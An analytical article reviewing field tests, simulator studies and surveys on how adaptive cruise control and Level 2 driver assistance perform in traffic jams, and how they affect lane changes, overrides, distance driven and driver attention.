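AAA's traffic-jam test provides the best available count of how often such situations cause problems for cars on sale. From 21 to 25 October 2024, its staff drove five 2024 models on Los Angeles motorways in nine morning and afternoon sessions. The Ford F-150 and Lexus RX 450h+ had hands-off systems, while the Honda Accord, Mazda CX-30 and Volkswagen Atlas had hands-on ones. Before the test, dealers aligned the wheels, calibrated the sensors and installed the latest software.

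All the cars drove the same routes at the same time, with at least one other vehicle between them. They normally kept to the third lane from the left. The drivers swapped cars between sessions so that one person's tolerance for late braking would not count against a single model. Drivers left the system on for as long as it worked and was safe to use.

The drivers used the closest following distance to limit cut-ins in every car except the Lexus, whose hands-free system was fixed at its second-closest setting. Owners who commute in dense traffic may well do the same, which would give them less time to react when the car ahead brakes.

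When drivers thought the system had behaved abnormally or unsafely, they pressed a button on a touch screen and described what had happened. Staff later checked each entry against video and pedal sensors. Over 1,708 miles and 80.9 hours, at an average of 21.1 mph (34 km/h), the drivers logged 533 "notable events" and intervened in 451 (85%), or about once every 11 minutes.

| Event | Total | Driver intervened | Hands-on cars: one every | Hands-off cars: one every |
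|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate response to a cut-in | 199 | 179 | 19 min | 42 min |
| Inadequate lane centring | 151 | 110 | 24 min | 64 min |
| No restart after a stop | 71 | 71 | 42 min | 32 h |
| Lane centring or ACC switched off | 57 | 55 | 62 min | 193 min |
| Inadequate braking | 43 | 30 | 79 min | 322 min |
| Other | 12 | 6 | 325 min | 643 min |
| All events | 533 | 451 | 6.7 min | 20 min |

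The lane-centring faults ranged from driving off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles. AAA suggests that heavy traffic contributes to these faults because nearby vehicles hide the lane markings.

The two groups differ most in restarting, so including it makes the hands-on cars look worse than counting only dangerous events would.

The Mazda also strongly affects the comparison, because it accounted for 218 of the 533 events, against 119 for the Honda, 100 for the Volkswagen, 52 for the Ford and 44 for the Lexus. Without it, the hands-on cars averaged one event every 9 minutes instead of every 6.7. The hands-off cars still went longer between events, but a little over twice as long rather than three times as long.

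The hands-off cars also prompted the driver to take hold of the wheel 126 times, or once every 15 minutes, often where lane markings were worn or the road curved. The table leaves out these requests, which AAA did not count as notable events because the car kept steering and controlling its speed. With the 81 interventions in these cars included, the driver had something to do roughly every 9 minutes, assuming that requests and interventions rarely coincided. Drivers of the hands-on cars intervened every 8 minutes and held the wheel throughout.

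These rates depend on what each driver considered normal. A nervous driver brakes for a cut-in that a calmer one would leave to the system, and swapping cars spreads this difference across the models without removing it. Staff looking for faults probably also noticed more than an owner would and reacted sooner.

The totals include only the cut-ins that a system handled badly. If twice as many drivers had cut in front of the hands-on cars, those cars would have had twice as many poor responses even with equally good software. Gap settings add to this uncertainty because one maker's closest setting may be longer than another's. AAA also drove no unassisted car on the same routes, so its figures don't show how often an unassisted driver would have had to brake sharply in the same traffic. Because AAA tested only five models, the results are more useful as a list of what goes wrong in a jam than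 as a ranking of hands-on and hands-off systems.

### Whether assisted drivers change lane less

AAA's drivers stayed in one lane because they were instructed to. Drivers who are free to choose may also stay in their lane, because following a slower car takes little effort with ACC. In focus groups cited by Schakel and colleagues, drivers said that with ACC they tended to stay in the slower lane and follow instead of overtaking. In Schakel and colleagues' own road study, drivers mostly changed lanes less with ACC on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

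Drivers tend to switch ACC off to change lanes, which also skews such comparisons. These lane changes are recorded as manual, so ACC would appear to reduce lane changes even if drivers made as many as before.

*Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* found no overall reduction in lane changes with adaptive cruise control (ACC) in a driving simulator. Its 29 participants drove a route through a small town and along a three-lane motorway six times, using ACC whenever they liked. In medium traffic with no mental arithmetic to do, they changed lanes more often with ACC on than off (9.4 versus 6.7 times per drive). ACC made no significant difference in the other five conditions.

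Those figures don't account for how long drivers had ACC on. In the heaviest traffic, when they had no arithmetic to do, drivers made 8.3 lane changes with ACC on and 9.3 with it off, but they had it on for only 43% of the time they were moving. They therefore changed lane slightly more often per minute with ACC on. Part of the difference comes from the route, since drivers avoided ACC in the town, where they had less reason to change lane. Unusually, pressing the simulator's brake neither slowed the car nor switched ACC off. Drivers had to use a button on the wheel instead, which may have led them to steer around slower cars when they would otherwise have braked. The traffic never stood still, so the experiment doesn't show what drivers do in a stationary queue.

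Assistance may affect how people change lane more than how often they do it. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) had 29 people overtake slow cars 12 times in each of three simulated motorway drives. In one drive, they had no assistance. In another, they used a Level 2 system and had to take back control to overtake. In the remaining drive, the car overtook by itself once the driver moved the indicator lever.

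With the Level 2 system, drivers signalled 7.1 s after the slow car had moved into their lane, compared with 6.0 s in manual driving. They then steered more sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.88 m/s² versus 0.73 m/s², and varied their speed more. The difference in steering shrank after about six manoeuvres but did not disappear. The controls may explain part of it, because drivers could switch the system off by turning the wheel more than 2 degrees, and most did so.

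The simulated road had a 70 mph limit and an empty overtaking lane, so starting a second late did no harm. In a dense queue, a usable gap in the next lane may close in that time. Sixty percent of the drivers preferred the system that overtook for them to the other one tested. It was labelled Level 3 in the experiment, but the drivers had to monitor it, which makes it supervised assistance.

### When the car makes the lane change

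Some Level 2 cars on sale can steer themselves into the next lane while the driver supervises. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this feature in live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville in autumn 2024. The researchers brought six cars, but one maker had blocked the feature on that stretch of road. The other five changed lanes at the driver's request. One could also propose a lane change for the driver to confirm, and another could start one on its own. The researchers identified 692 lane changes, including manual ones, from satellite positioning, video and passengers' notes.

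Each system changed lanes in nearly the same way every time, whatever the car's forward speed. One car took about 5 s and reached a sideways speed of about 1.3 m/s. The other four took 7 s or more and peaked at 0.8 to 0.9 m/s, slower than most of the human drivers. None of the drivers or passengers complained that the quick lane changes felt unsafe or uncomfortable.

A slow lane change is gentle on the people in the car but gives the surrounding traffic more time to change. A car closing at 2 m/s in the next lane gains 10 m during a 5 s manoeuvre and 16 m during an 8 s one. A few drivers in the test took the wheel back halfway through the lane change. The researchers suspect they were impatient, because the video showed no danger.

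Some Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) switched their systems off because they found that the car changed lanes too often or for no apparent reason. One described the car waiting with its indicator on beside a gap that was too small, holding up or confusing the drivers behind, until the user took over.

To measure safety margins, Mattas and colleagues had one car change lane while another of their cars drove close by in the target lane. They obtained enough data for three models, with 161 lane changes, some of them manual, less than 100 m ahead of another test car. They compared the distance at the start of each manoeuvre with the minimum in UN Regulation No 171:

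minimum distance = closing speed × 1.4 s + closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + own speed × 1 s

In the formula, the driver behind takes 1.4 s to react, brakes at 3 m/s² and ends up 1 s behind the car that moved over. A car moving over at 10 m/s in front of one doing 14 m/s would need a gap of 5.6 + 2.7 + 10 = 18.3 m. If both were doing 10 m/s, 10 m would be enough.

All three systems sometimes started with less than this minimum, and so did the human drivers. The rule does not apply in the United States, so the makers broke no regulation. But the comparison suggests that the same car model may behave differently in Europe.

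The team also recorded how hard the driver behind braked. In most cases, the driver braked moderately or not at all (less than 0.5 m/s²). Once, a car using assistance cut in so closely that the driver behind had to brake harder than 3 m/s². People in the cars involved called the situation unsafe, and the researchers decided not to repeat it. They argue that the system behaves so consistently that it probably does the same on other roads. The concern is reasonable, but a single event cannot show how often this happens, especially in a test that deliberately placed a car near the gap.

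Drivers behind the lane-changing cars braked less often than a simulated attentive driver would have. The researchers attribute this to relaxation, which means that some assisted lane changes went smoothly only because the driver behind tolerated a short gap. A car on ordinary ACC might have braked to restore its full distance. Even moderate braking can start a stop-and-go wave in traffic that is already close to jamming.

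Driverless cars may leave other drivers more room. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, sorted 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo cars into "cooperative" and "defective" ones, using measures such as how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the car crossed the lane line. The Waymo cars were cooperative more often than human drivers, when changing lane and when another car moved in ahead of them. However, a clustering program separated the two groups, and the researchers present the work mainly as a method because the position data contain errors. The recordings also come from city streets and from Level 4 cars, which need no supervising driver, so they are weak evidence about Level 2 cars on a crowded motorway.

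## When drivers use assistance, and whether they drive more

Drivers in a jam often take over from adaptive cruise control (ACC) for a few seconds, or switch it off, because another car is cutting in or because they would have driven differently from the system. These decisions determine how much of a jam the system drives. Assistance may also affect whether people drive into the traffic at all. Gaps and headways in this section are measured from bumper to bumper.

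### What the driver can change

After switching ACC on, the driver can adjust the set speed and the following distance. In a slow queue, the set speed has no effect while the car ahead is moving slower than that speed, but it limits how fast the driver's car can close a gap that has opened.

Pressing the accelerator overrides ACC temporarily, but braking turns it off until the driver turns it back on, often with a "resume" button that restores the previous settings.

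Drivers rarely brake hard when they deactivate ACC. *Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017) cites a Dutch field test of older ACC systems by Viti and colleagues, in which only 5 to 10% of deactivations involved hard braking. In 65 to 70% the driver braked lightly, and in the rest the driver did not brake. Drivers are more likely to step in when the risk is higher. The paper also cites a study by Xiong and Boyle, where drivers braked in 56% of near-crashes when ACC was already slowing the car, but in only 7% of low-risk cases. Light braking is still most common because low-risk cases occur far more often.

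### Rush hour on the A99

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) studied how drivers behave after they intervene, in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*. In the summer of 2015, 23 BMW employees each drove 46 km on the A99 motorway around Munich during the morning or evening rush hour. None had helped to develop the system, and six had never used driver assistance. The car was a 2013 BMW 5 Series with full-range ACC and a choice of headways from 1.0 to 2.2 s. Participants practised on the first stretch, and were asked to drive the remaining 35.5 km as they normally would, using ACC when they thought it appropriate.

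The drivers overrode ACC 207 times and deactivated it 119 times, 100 of them with the brake. In total, they intervened about once every 2.5 km. The number of overrides per driver ranged from none to 43. The system also switched itself off 52 times, mostly because the car had stood still for more than 3 s.

The researchers used a mixed-effects model to estimate the average speed or gap for every second from 10 s before to 10 s after interventions, in each traffic density and system state. They compared consecutive seconds to find how long the speed or gap kept changing. They classed traffic as dense if there were more than 22 vehicles per kilometre of lane or, where the road sensors gave no usable data, if the car ahead averaged less than 80 km/h.

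| Traffic | Speed after deactivating | Gap after deactivating | Speed after overriding | Gap after overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 126 → 105 km/h in 8 s | 48.6 → 40.9 m | 115 → 119 km/h in 5 s | 44.1 → 48.1 m |
| Medium | 102 → 83 km/h in 9 s | no significant change | 97.8 → 98.6 km/h in 3 s | no significant change |
| Dense | 44.4 → 33.9 km/h in 4 s | 22.8 → 17.6 m | 37.3 → 44.7 km/h in 5 s | 16.3 → 17.7 m |

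The paper gives the speed increase after overriding in dense traffic as 6.5 km/h, although the two speeds it reports differ by 7.4 km/h.

In dense traffic, drivers who deactivated ACC ended up about 5 m closer to the car ahead, but their time headway barely changed because they also slowed down. The gap was 22.8 m at 44.4 km/h before deactivation and 17.6 m at 33.9 km/h after, which is about 1.9 s in both cases. In the older road study by Pauwelussen and Feenstra, the average headway fell from 1.79 to 1.40 s after deactivation. The ACC in that study did not work at low speeds, and the study did not analyse dense traffic separately.

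Switching ACC off may not have caused the slowdown, because drivers mostly did so when closing on a slower car, and ACC would have had to slow down as well. To test this, Varotto and colleagues compared individual drivers just after deactivation with their own manual driving at similar gaps and closing speeds. One driver braked at an average of 1.15 m/s² just after deactivating ACC and 0.18 m/s² in manual driving, and another at 0.72 and 0.20 m/s². These averages come from only 17 one-second observations in each condition for the first driver and seven for the second. Drivers also usually switch ACC off by pressing the brake pedal, so the seconds after a deactivation nearly always include some braking, which biases the comparison.

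Whatever its cause, the slowdown affects the cars behind. It is gentle, at 10.5 km/h in 4 s (about 0.7 m/s²), but a line of string-unstable ACC cars could amplify it. In 29% of cases, drivers had ACC back on 10 s after deactivating it.

### What makes drivers step in

The 2017 paper predicts each decision from the same drives. ACC controlled the speed 84% of the time, drivers overrode it 3% of the time, and it was off the remaining 13%. The researchers left out interventions within 10 s of a lane change. While ACC was following another car, drivers deactivated it every 7 minutes and overrode it every 4 minutes on average.

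The model treats every second as a choice between leaving ACC alone, deactivating it and overriding it. It gives deactivating a score D and overriding a score O, based on the traffic, the road and the driver, and sets the score for leaving ACC alone at zero:

probability of deactivating = e^D ÷ (1 + e^D + e^O)

The formula for the probability of overriding has e^O in the numerator instead. Both probabilities are tiny in any one second, so adding 1 to D or O multiplies the corresponding probability by almost e, or 2.7. For example, the model adds 0.106 to D for each km/h by which the car is closing on the one ahead, so closing 10 km/h faster makes a deactivation about 2.9 times as likely. The table gives the main effects as multipliers like this one.

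| Situation | Deactivating | Overriding |
|---|---|---|
| A car will cut in within 3 s | × 5.8 | no significant effect |
| A car has just cut in | no significant effect | × 6.7 |
| Within 1.6 km of an exit | × 6.9 | no significant effect |
| Near an on-ramp | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Closing 10 km/h faster | × 2.9 | × 0.6 |
| Driver is a woman | no significant effect | × 0.4 |

Drivers tended to deactivate ACC before a cut-in and to press the accelerator after one. Pressing the accelerator fits the relaxation described in the previous section, since a driver content with a short gap has to do so to stop ACC from braking for a longer one. It is less certain that drivers deactivated ACC because they expected a cut-in. The researchers could not observe what drivers expected, so they assumed that drivers foresaw every cut-in that happened in the next 3 s. Some drivers may have braked for another reason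 and left a space that another driver then took.

Nearly half of the overrides came within 7 s of the driver switching ACC on, and three quarters came while the car was slowing down. This suggests that drivers often disagreed with the system's first action.

With everything else equal, drivers were about a third less likely to intervene at 30 km/h than at 90 km/h. They may still intervene often in jams, because jams bring more merging, cut-ins and sudden differences in speed.

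More experienced drivers also seemed to override ACC less, though the evidence for this was weaker. Previous experience with driver assistance made no significant difference. The study included only eight women and 15 men, all from one employer, so these differences between drivers may not hold in general.

The Dutch naturalistic study of ACC and lane centring by Varotto and colleagues predicts when drivers would start speeding or following at less than 1 s, not when they would switch the systems on or off, so it cannot check these results directly. The odds that a driver would be speeding in the next 10 s were about 57% lower with ACC in control than in manual driving, but some 13 times higher when the driver was overriding it. This increase is probably more because drivers who wanted to speed pressed the accelerator than because pressing it tempted them to speed. Drivers with more years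 of experience were less likely to speed, and traffic density had no significant effect. The study covered only motorways with limits of 100 km/h or more, so it has little bearing on stop-and-go traffic.

The same paper cites two other naturalistic studies of when people use Level 2 systems. Russell and colleagues found that drivers used them more in light to medium traffic, on interstate motorways and in clear weather. Orlovska and colleagues found that occasional users switched the system on only at higher speeds and on longer trips, while frequent users also used it at low speeds and on short trips.

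### Complex traffic and a busy mind

Preoccupied drivers might use ACC more, to save effort, or less, because supervising it adds to their work. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* tested this in a simulator. Its 29 participants added pairs of two-digit numbers aloud in half of their drives. The table shows the share of their moving time that they had ACC on.

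| Traffic on the route | No arithmetic | With arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 37 vehicles | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| 80 vehicles | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 80 vehicles and three roadworks | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Doing arithmetic made almost no difference to how much participants used ACC, which was on for an average of 48.4% of the time without arithmetic and 48.3% with it. Use varied widely between participants. Some never used ACC in a given drive, while others had it on for more than 80% of the time. Arithmetic is also less demanding than some of what occupies drivers on a real commute.

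The only significant difference in ACC use was between the lightest traffic and the route with roadworks. More than doubling the number of vehicles had little effect on its own, so the roadworks may have mattered more than traffic density. The roadworks closed lanes and lowered the speed limit to 70 km/h, and ACC did not adjust to the limit automatically. Participants switched ACC on about as often in every condition, between three and four times a drive, so they left it on for shorter periods in the hardest traffic.

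Drivers in Munich used ACC for most of a rush-hour trip. The results may differ because the Munich route was all motorway, whereas the simulated one included a town where people avoided ACC.

### Forecasts that leave the system on

Most traffic simulations assume that ACC stays on from start to finish, as Lapardhaja and colleagues did in their forecasts of city gridlock. If half of the drivers in their queue of 100 Corollas on the medium gap setting took over before they stopped, the queue would be about 880 m long instead of 1,031 m. The timing matters because switching ACC off after the car has stopped doesn't change the gap.

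Some simulators do let drivers switch, but by fixed rules. In one by Klunder and colleagues, described in the 2017 paper, drivers deactivate ACC when the acceleration they want differs from the system's by more than 3.5 m/s² and their speed differs enough from that of the car ahead in the left lane. Drivers in Munich braked at only about 1 m/s² in the first seconds after deactivating ACC, so this rule would miss most of their deactivations. It also makes every driver react alike, although one person in Munich pressed the accelerator 43 times and another never did.

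A more realistic simulation would draw each driver's decisions from probabilities like those in the Munich model and add the slowdown or burst of speed that follows. An early, gentle slowdown by an alert driver might spare the cars behind from harder braking, but frequent switching might add disturbances. Varotto and colleagues suggest that the speed changes could make a line of cars string-unstable if many of them have ACC, but they did not simulate this.

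### Cars that restart by themselves

Full-range ACC systems differ in how long they can be stopped and still restart by themselves. The 2013 BMW restarted only after stops of less than 3 s. According to Varotto and colleagues, the newer BMWs in the Dutch study restarted after stops of up to 30 s and the Tesla after stops of up to 5 minutes. In Munich, the system switched itself off 52 times, 42 of them during stops of more than 3 s. A longer limit would have prevented at least some of those 42.

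The Munich results show that people will use full-range ACC in heavy traffic. One driver reactivated it after a standstill as soon as the car ahead moved off. Schakel and colleagues recorded little ACC use in congestion, partly because the systems in half of their cars did not work at low speed. The restart function is not the only difference between the two groups, though, because Schakel's drivers used their own cars, while the Munich drivers were BMW employees trying out a company car on a single drive.

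Surveys suggest that driver assistance has changed some owners' habits but not others'. *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) reports that drivers use Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, more often and in more kinds of traffic than other makers' systems. Another survey, summarised in Fleet Management Weekly's *Will Tesla’s Autopilot System Change Vehicle Use?*, sorted American Tesla owners into four groups. The keenest group used Autopilot about 90% of the time, while the most cautious used it on a quarter of their trips, and only on motorways without traffic. All of these owners had a system that could stop and restart in a queue, but this evidently did not persuade everyone to use it in traffic.

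### Whether assistance makes people drive more

If sitting in traffic becomes less tiring, people may mind it less. They might leave home during rush hour instead of waiting, drive where they used to take the train, or accept a job further away. Each would put more cars into the jam.

Some owners say they drive more with assistance. For *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles are Making More Trips* (Hardman, 2020), researchers at the University of California, Davis, interviewed 36 Autopilot users. *Driverless Cars Won't Be Good for the Environment* (2022), an article by the researchers in Route Fifty, reports that the drivers were generally more willing to sit in traffic and took more long-distance trips, which they put down to greater comfort and less stress. Interviews can suggest why people might drive more, but they can't establish how much more. These owners also had electric cars that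 were cheap to run, which is a reason to drive more with or without Autopilot.

In a larger survey, *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, 36% of 628 Autopilot users reported more long-distance travel. Respondents judged for themselves how their travel had changed and why, and their actual trips were not measured. The result is also weak evidence about traffic jams, since much long-distance driving is on open motorways.

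A survey of 630 Tesla owners found that those with Autopilot drove 4,888 more miles (7,870 km) a year than similar owners without it, according to press coverage quoted in Legally Sociable's *If automated vehicles lead to more miles driven* (2021). The analysis adjusted for income, commute and type of community.

The obvious objection is self-selection. Someone who expects to drive 20,000 miles a year gets twice as much use out of Autopilot as someone who drives 10,000, and so has more reason to pay for it. Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) raised this objection, along with the possibility that people who drive a lot become more comfortable with the system. Adjusting for commutes removes part of the problem but doesn't account for other driving, such as regular weekend trips to distant relatives. It could also hide some of the real effect if Autopilot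 led people to accept longer commutes.

*Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (McCahill, 2022) describes a University of Texas at Austin study that linked ACC and lane guidance to more driving, even after controlling for people's natural tendencies. Self-selection is therefore less likely to explain the whole link. But nobody assigned the cars at random, so the result depends on how well the statistical model captured those tendencies. A more convincing test would record people's mileage and departure times for a year before and a year after they got the system, and compare them with those of similar people who bought the same car without it.

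### A chauffeur in place of automation

The Davis researchers also tested how people would use a driverless car. In late 2019 and early 2020, they gave 43 Sacramento households a chauffeur to drive for them. Route Fifty reports that these households' cars travelled 60% farther.

The researchers measured changes in real travel, and self-selection is a smaller problem because they compared each household with its own earlier driving. Still, the households knew the chauffeur was temporary, which may have encouraged them to make extra trips. A chauffeur can also do things that traffic jam assist cannot, such as collecting a child while the parents stay at home. The chauffeur experiment is therefore evidence about Level 4 cars, and the 60% change does not apply to drivers who have to watch the road in a queue.

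### A review of 195 estimates

A 2026 review by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington, published in *Travel Behaviour and Society*, combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average rise of 5.95% in the distance vehicles travel (Nordqvist, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, 2026). The university's account gives rises of about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for others (Lopez, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, 2026). The figures include trips with nobody on board. They cover Levels 4 and 5 (AutoConnectedCar, *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock*, 2026), where a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, so they are not estimates for ACC or Level 2.

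The estimates also come mostly from simulations, as Riggs (2026) found in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* after reviewing the studies behind the average. Many of these simulations assume that automation makes travel cheaper or less of a burden, so they almost inevitably predict more travel. Averaging 195 such estimates does not make that assumption more certain.

Riggs prefers data from working robotaxis, and points out that the share of Waymo's distance driven empty has fallen from about 63% to 44% since 2023. The cars now cover 1.8 km for every kilometre with a passenger, down from 2.7 km, but a person making the same trip in their own car covers only 1 km. Unless the passengers share rides or would otherwise have taken a taxi, which also drives around empty, the measured figure implies far more additional traffic than the modelled 5.3%.

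Even a small increase in driving can matter on a road that is already full. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports that Mattingly told Vox such an increase would be enough to "break the road" by jamming key intersections. In the earlier roadworks example, where 4,000 vehicles an hour arrive and 3,000 get through, 5.95% more arrivals would make the queue grow by about 1,240 vehicles an hour instead of 1,000, or 24% faster. That holds only if the extra trips are on the same road during rush hour, since an empty car driving home at midday would add just as much distance without lengthening that queue.

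## Attention and phone use in slow traffic

A driver using a Level 2 system in a jam still has to watch the road. Drivers may look away more in slow traffic because a collision at walking pace seems unlikely to hurt anyone, or less because a dense queue gives them more to watch, including brake lights, short gaps and cars edging in from the next lane.

A simple calculation gives some support to both. Suppose a car travels at 5 m/s (18 km/h), 10 m bumper to bumper behind another, and the car ahead brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². If neither the system nor the driver responds, the cars collide after 2.8 s, at 18 km/h. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 45 m, the same braking leads to a collision after 5.5 s, at a closing speed of 59 km/h. The driver in the queue has about half as long to look back at the road, but the crash would be much milder.

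### Busy traffic and slow traffic

For *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013) had 49 people drive in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person drove on a three-lane motorway for about 45 minutes manually and 45 minutes with a system that steered and controlled speed. Each drive included a stretch with 500 vehicles an hour in each lane and another with 1,500. The drivers had to supervise the system, so it would now be classed as Level 2. They could bring magazines and hand-held games, listen to the radio or play a DVD on a screen in the centre of the dashboard.

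| Share of time | Manual | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the centre of the road | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| DVD playing | 2.6% | 32.5% |
| Radio on | 41.1% | 54.1% |
| Eyes at least three-quarters closed | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The first row counts fixations within a 6° circle around the spot where each driver looked most often, so a glance at a mirror counts as looking away.

With the system on, drivers looked at the road more and closed their eyes less in heavy traffic than in light traffic. In manual driving, the amount of traffic made no difference to either. This supports the second prediction, although the effect of traffic on gaze only just reached statistical significance. Drivers had good reason to watch more closely in heavy traffic, because the system improved car-following only in light traffic, where it reduced the time they spent with a time to collision below 20 s.

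Jamson and colleagues analysed traffic density separately, but their heavy traffic was uneven in speed rather than stop-and-go, so their results don't show what drivers do at walking pace. Watching a film is also less risky in a simulator than on a road.

*Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Naujoks and colleagues that supports the first prediction. Drivers using assistance in a Mercedes took up the most other tasks at 30 to 80 km/h, which on a motorway usually means congested but moving traffic. The experimenters had asked them to do as many tasks as possible, so the result suggests when drivers felt able to look away, but may not show how often they would on an ordinary trip.

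These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Jamson and colleagues varied the number of vehicles while Naujoks and colleagues compared speeds. A traffic jam is both dense and slow. Having a car ahead also affects where people look. In a ten-month naturalistic study by Morando and colleagues, 17 drivers looked at the centre of the road about 3% less with Level 2 assistance on, but about 4% more when following another vehicle. Since drivers in a queue are nearly always following someone, assistance and congestion could have opposite effects on their gaze.

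### Phones on the commute

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) tested whether assistance itself leads people to pick up their phones. The researchers lent Level 2 cars to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City, none of whom had used such a system before, for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, they told the commuters to leave the system off. Observers coded video of motorway driving from that day and from one ordinary day with similar weather. Tape on the observers' monitors hid the icons that showed whether the system was active. The video totalled 297 hours, 124 of them with Level 2 on.

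On ordinary days, drivers texted more with the system on than when they chose to drive manually. Listening to the radio was the only activity that was more common with the system on than on days when they had to drive manually. Neither texting nor the total of all recorded activities differed significantly in that comparison.

Days without the system are a fairer comparison than manual driving by choice, because drivers chose manual control more often in difficult conditions, when they may also have been less willing to text. On days without the system, drivers texted less on average than with it on, but more than when they chose to drive manually. Assistance may therefore have slightly increased texting, but 30 drivers were too few to confirm this. The drivers also knew that a camera was filming them.

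Cooper and colleagues scored each stretch of road for difficulty, based on traffic, weather, roadworks and similar problems, of which slow traffic was the most common. Drivers used the system less as the score rose, but the researchers did not test whether they also texted less. They also did not analyse attention in congestion separately.

Stapel and colleagues did analyse slow traffic separately, but only for how much drivers used the systems. They studied ten drivers in the Netherlands, apparently the same ten that Varotto, Mons and colleagues studied during a month of manual driving and two months with Level 2 automation. On motorways, the Tesla drivers used the automation 63% of the time and the BMW drivers 57%. Use was highest below 30 km/h and above 80 km/h.

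When the researchers gave each trip equal weight, however, Level 2 use was lowest between 10 and 60 km/h. Most slow spells were short, and only 11% of the trips with slow motorway driving had more than 3 minutes of it. Drivers seem to have handled brief slowdowns themselves and turned the system on in longer jams, so most of the time they spent supervising it in slow traffic was in long queues.

Stapel and colleagues could not establish how well drivers supervised the Level 2 system. They tried to infer where drivers were looking from the angle of their heads, but their software was right only 69% of the time, so they measured how much the head angle varied instead. Side-to-side head angle varied about as much with Level 2 on as in the month of manual driving, but less than when people later chose to drive manually, so the result again depended on the comparison used. Head movement is also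 hard to interpret, because a driver staring at a phone and one staring at the car ahead may both keep their heads still. The researchers did not analyse head movement by speed.

### Distraction after the first few weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road safety research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to assistance. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel. The researchers counted phone use, eating, grooming and other activities that occupied both the eyes and the hands.

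Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. In the first two groups, distracting activities became more likely with Pilot Assist on in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was highly distracted from the start, and was doing something else for more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In all three groups, distraction was more common with the system on than in manual driving.

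The third group may have differed for reasons other than the software. Its members had to drive at least 100 miles (160 km) a week on motorways to take part, and their training emphasised the system's benefits. They held a phone for 9.0% of their driving time, including manual driving, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the other groups. The group had nine people, so a few heavy phone users could account for much of its phone use.

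Reagan and colleagues did not set days when drivers had to leave the system off, so some of the difference from manual driving may come from the conditions in which people chose to use it. The rise over the month in the first two groups is harder to explain this way. It may reflect growing comfort with a borrowed car, since Cooper and colleagues found that phone use increased over the weeks whether or not Level 2 was on. Stapel and colleagues cite a four-week study by Russell and colleagues in which 120 drivers did other things 60% of the time, whether or not assistance was on.

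The Volvo study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), provides little evidence about jams because it excluded driving at 25 mph (40 km/h) or less. AAA's cars averaged 21 mph in Los Angeles traffic, so this limit would exclude much of a typical jam. The study's recordings date from 2016 to 2019, so they are evidence about older cars and phones.

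### Less tiring driving

Many owners say assistance leaves them less tired and more aware of traffic. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 73 of 103 Tesla users described a lower workload with Autopilot, and 47 said they were more aware of their surroundings. A driver who no longer has to make small corrections to speed and steering could use that time to look further up the queue.

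But some of the same interviews describe drivers who stopped monitoring the system, let their minds wander or fell asleep. The researchers recruited mainly through online Tesla communities, whose members may be unusually enthusiastic. Some users also had an early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Twenty-five of them said it increased their workload because they had to be ready for mistakes at any moment.

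Tests on real roads give some support to the idea that assistance frees attention. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes an AAA Foundation experiment on mental workload in which the Salt Lake City commuters also took part. They drove two stretches of motorway, one more demanding than the other, with and without Level 2, before and after their weeks of commuting. Behavioural tests suggested that they paid more attention to the road with the system on. After the commuting period, attention with the system on had fallen on the easier stretch. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain showed no sign of reduced attention.

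A researcher sat in the car during these tests, which probably discouraged drivers from picking up their phones. The results show that drivers can stay attentive with assistance on, but not that they do when alone. In surveys, the same drivers reported less stress but said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander.

The evidence on sleepiness is mixed. Jamson and colleagues found that drivers' eyes were closed for about twice as long with the system on, although heavy traffic reduced the difference. Cooper and colleagues saw more yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding when drivers used Level 2 than when they chose to drive manually, but no significant difference between Level 2 and days when drivers had to drive manually. People may turn the system on when they are already tired. In the Dutch study, the manual share of motorway driving fell from 40.0% in the first half hour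 of a trip to 27.5% in the second, which would fit that explanation. Assistance might still help a driver arrive less tired after a short trip, but supervising it for a long time could make the same person drowsy.

### How a car monitors its driver

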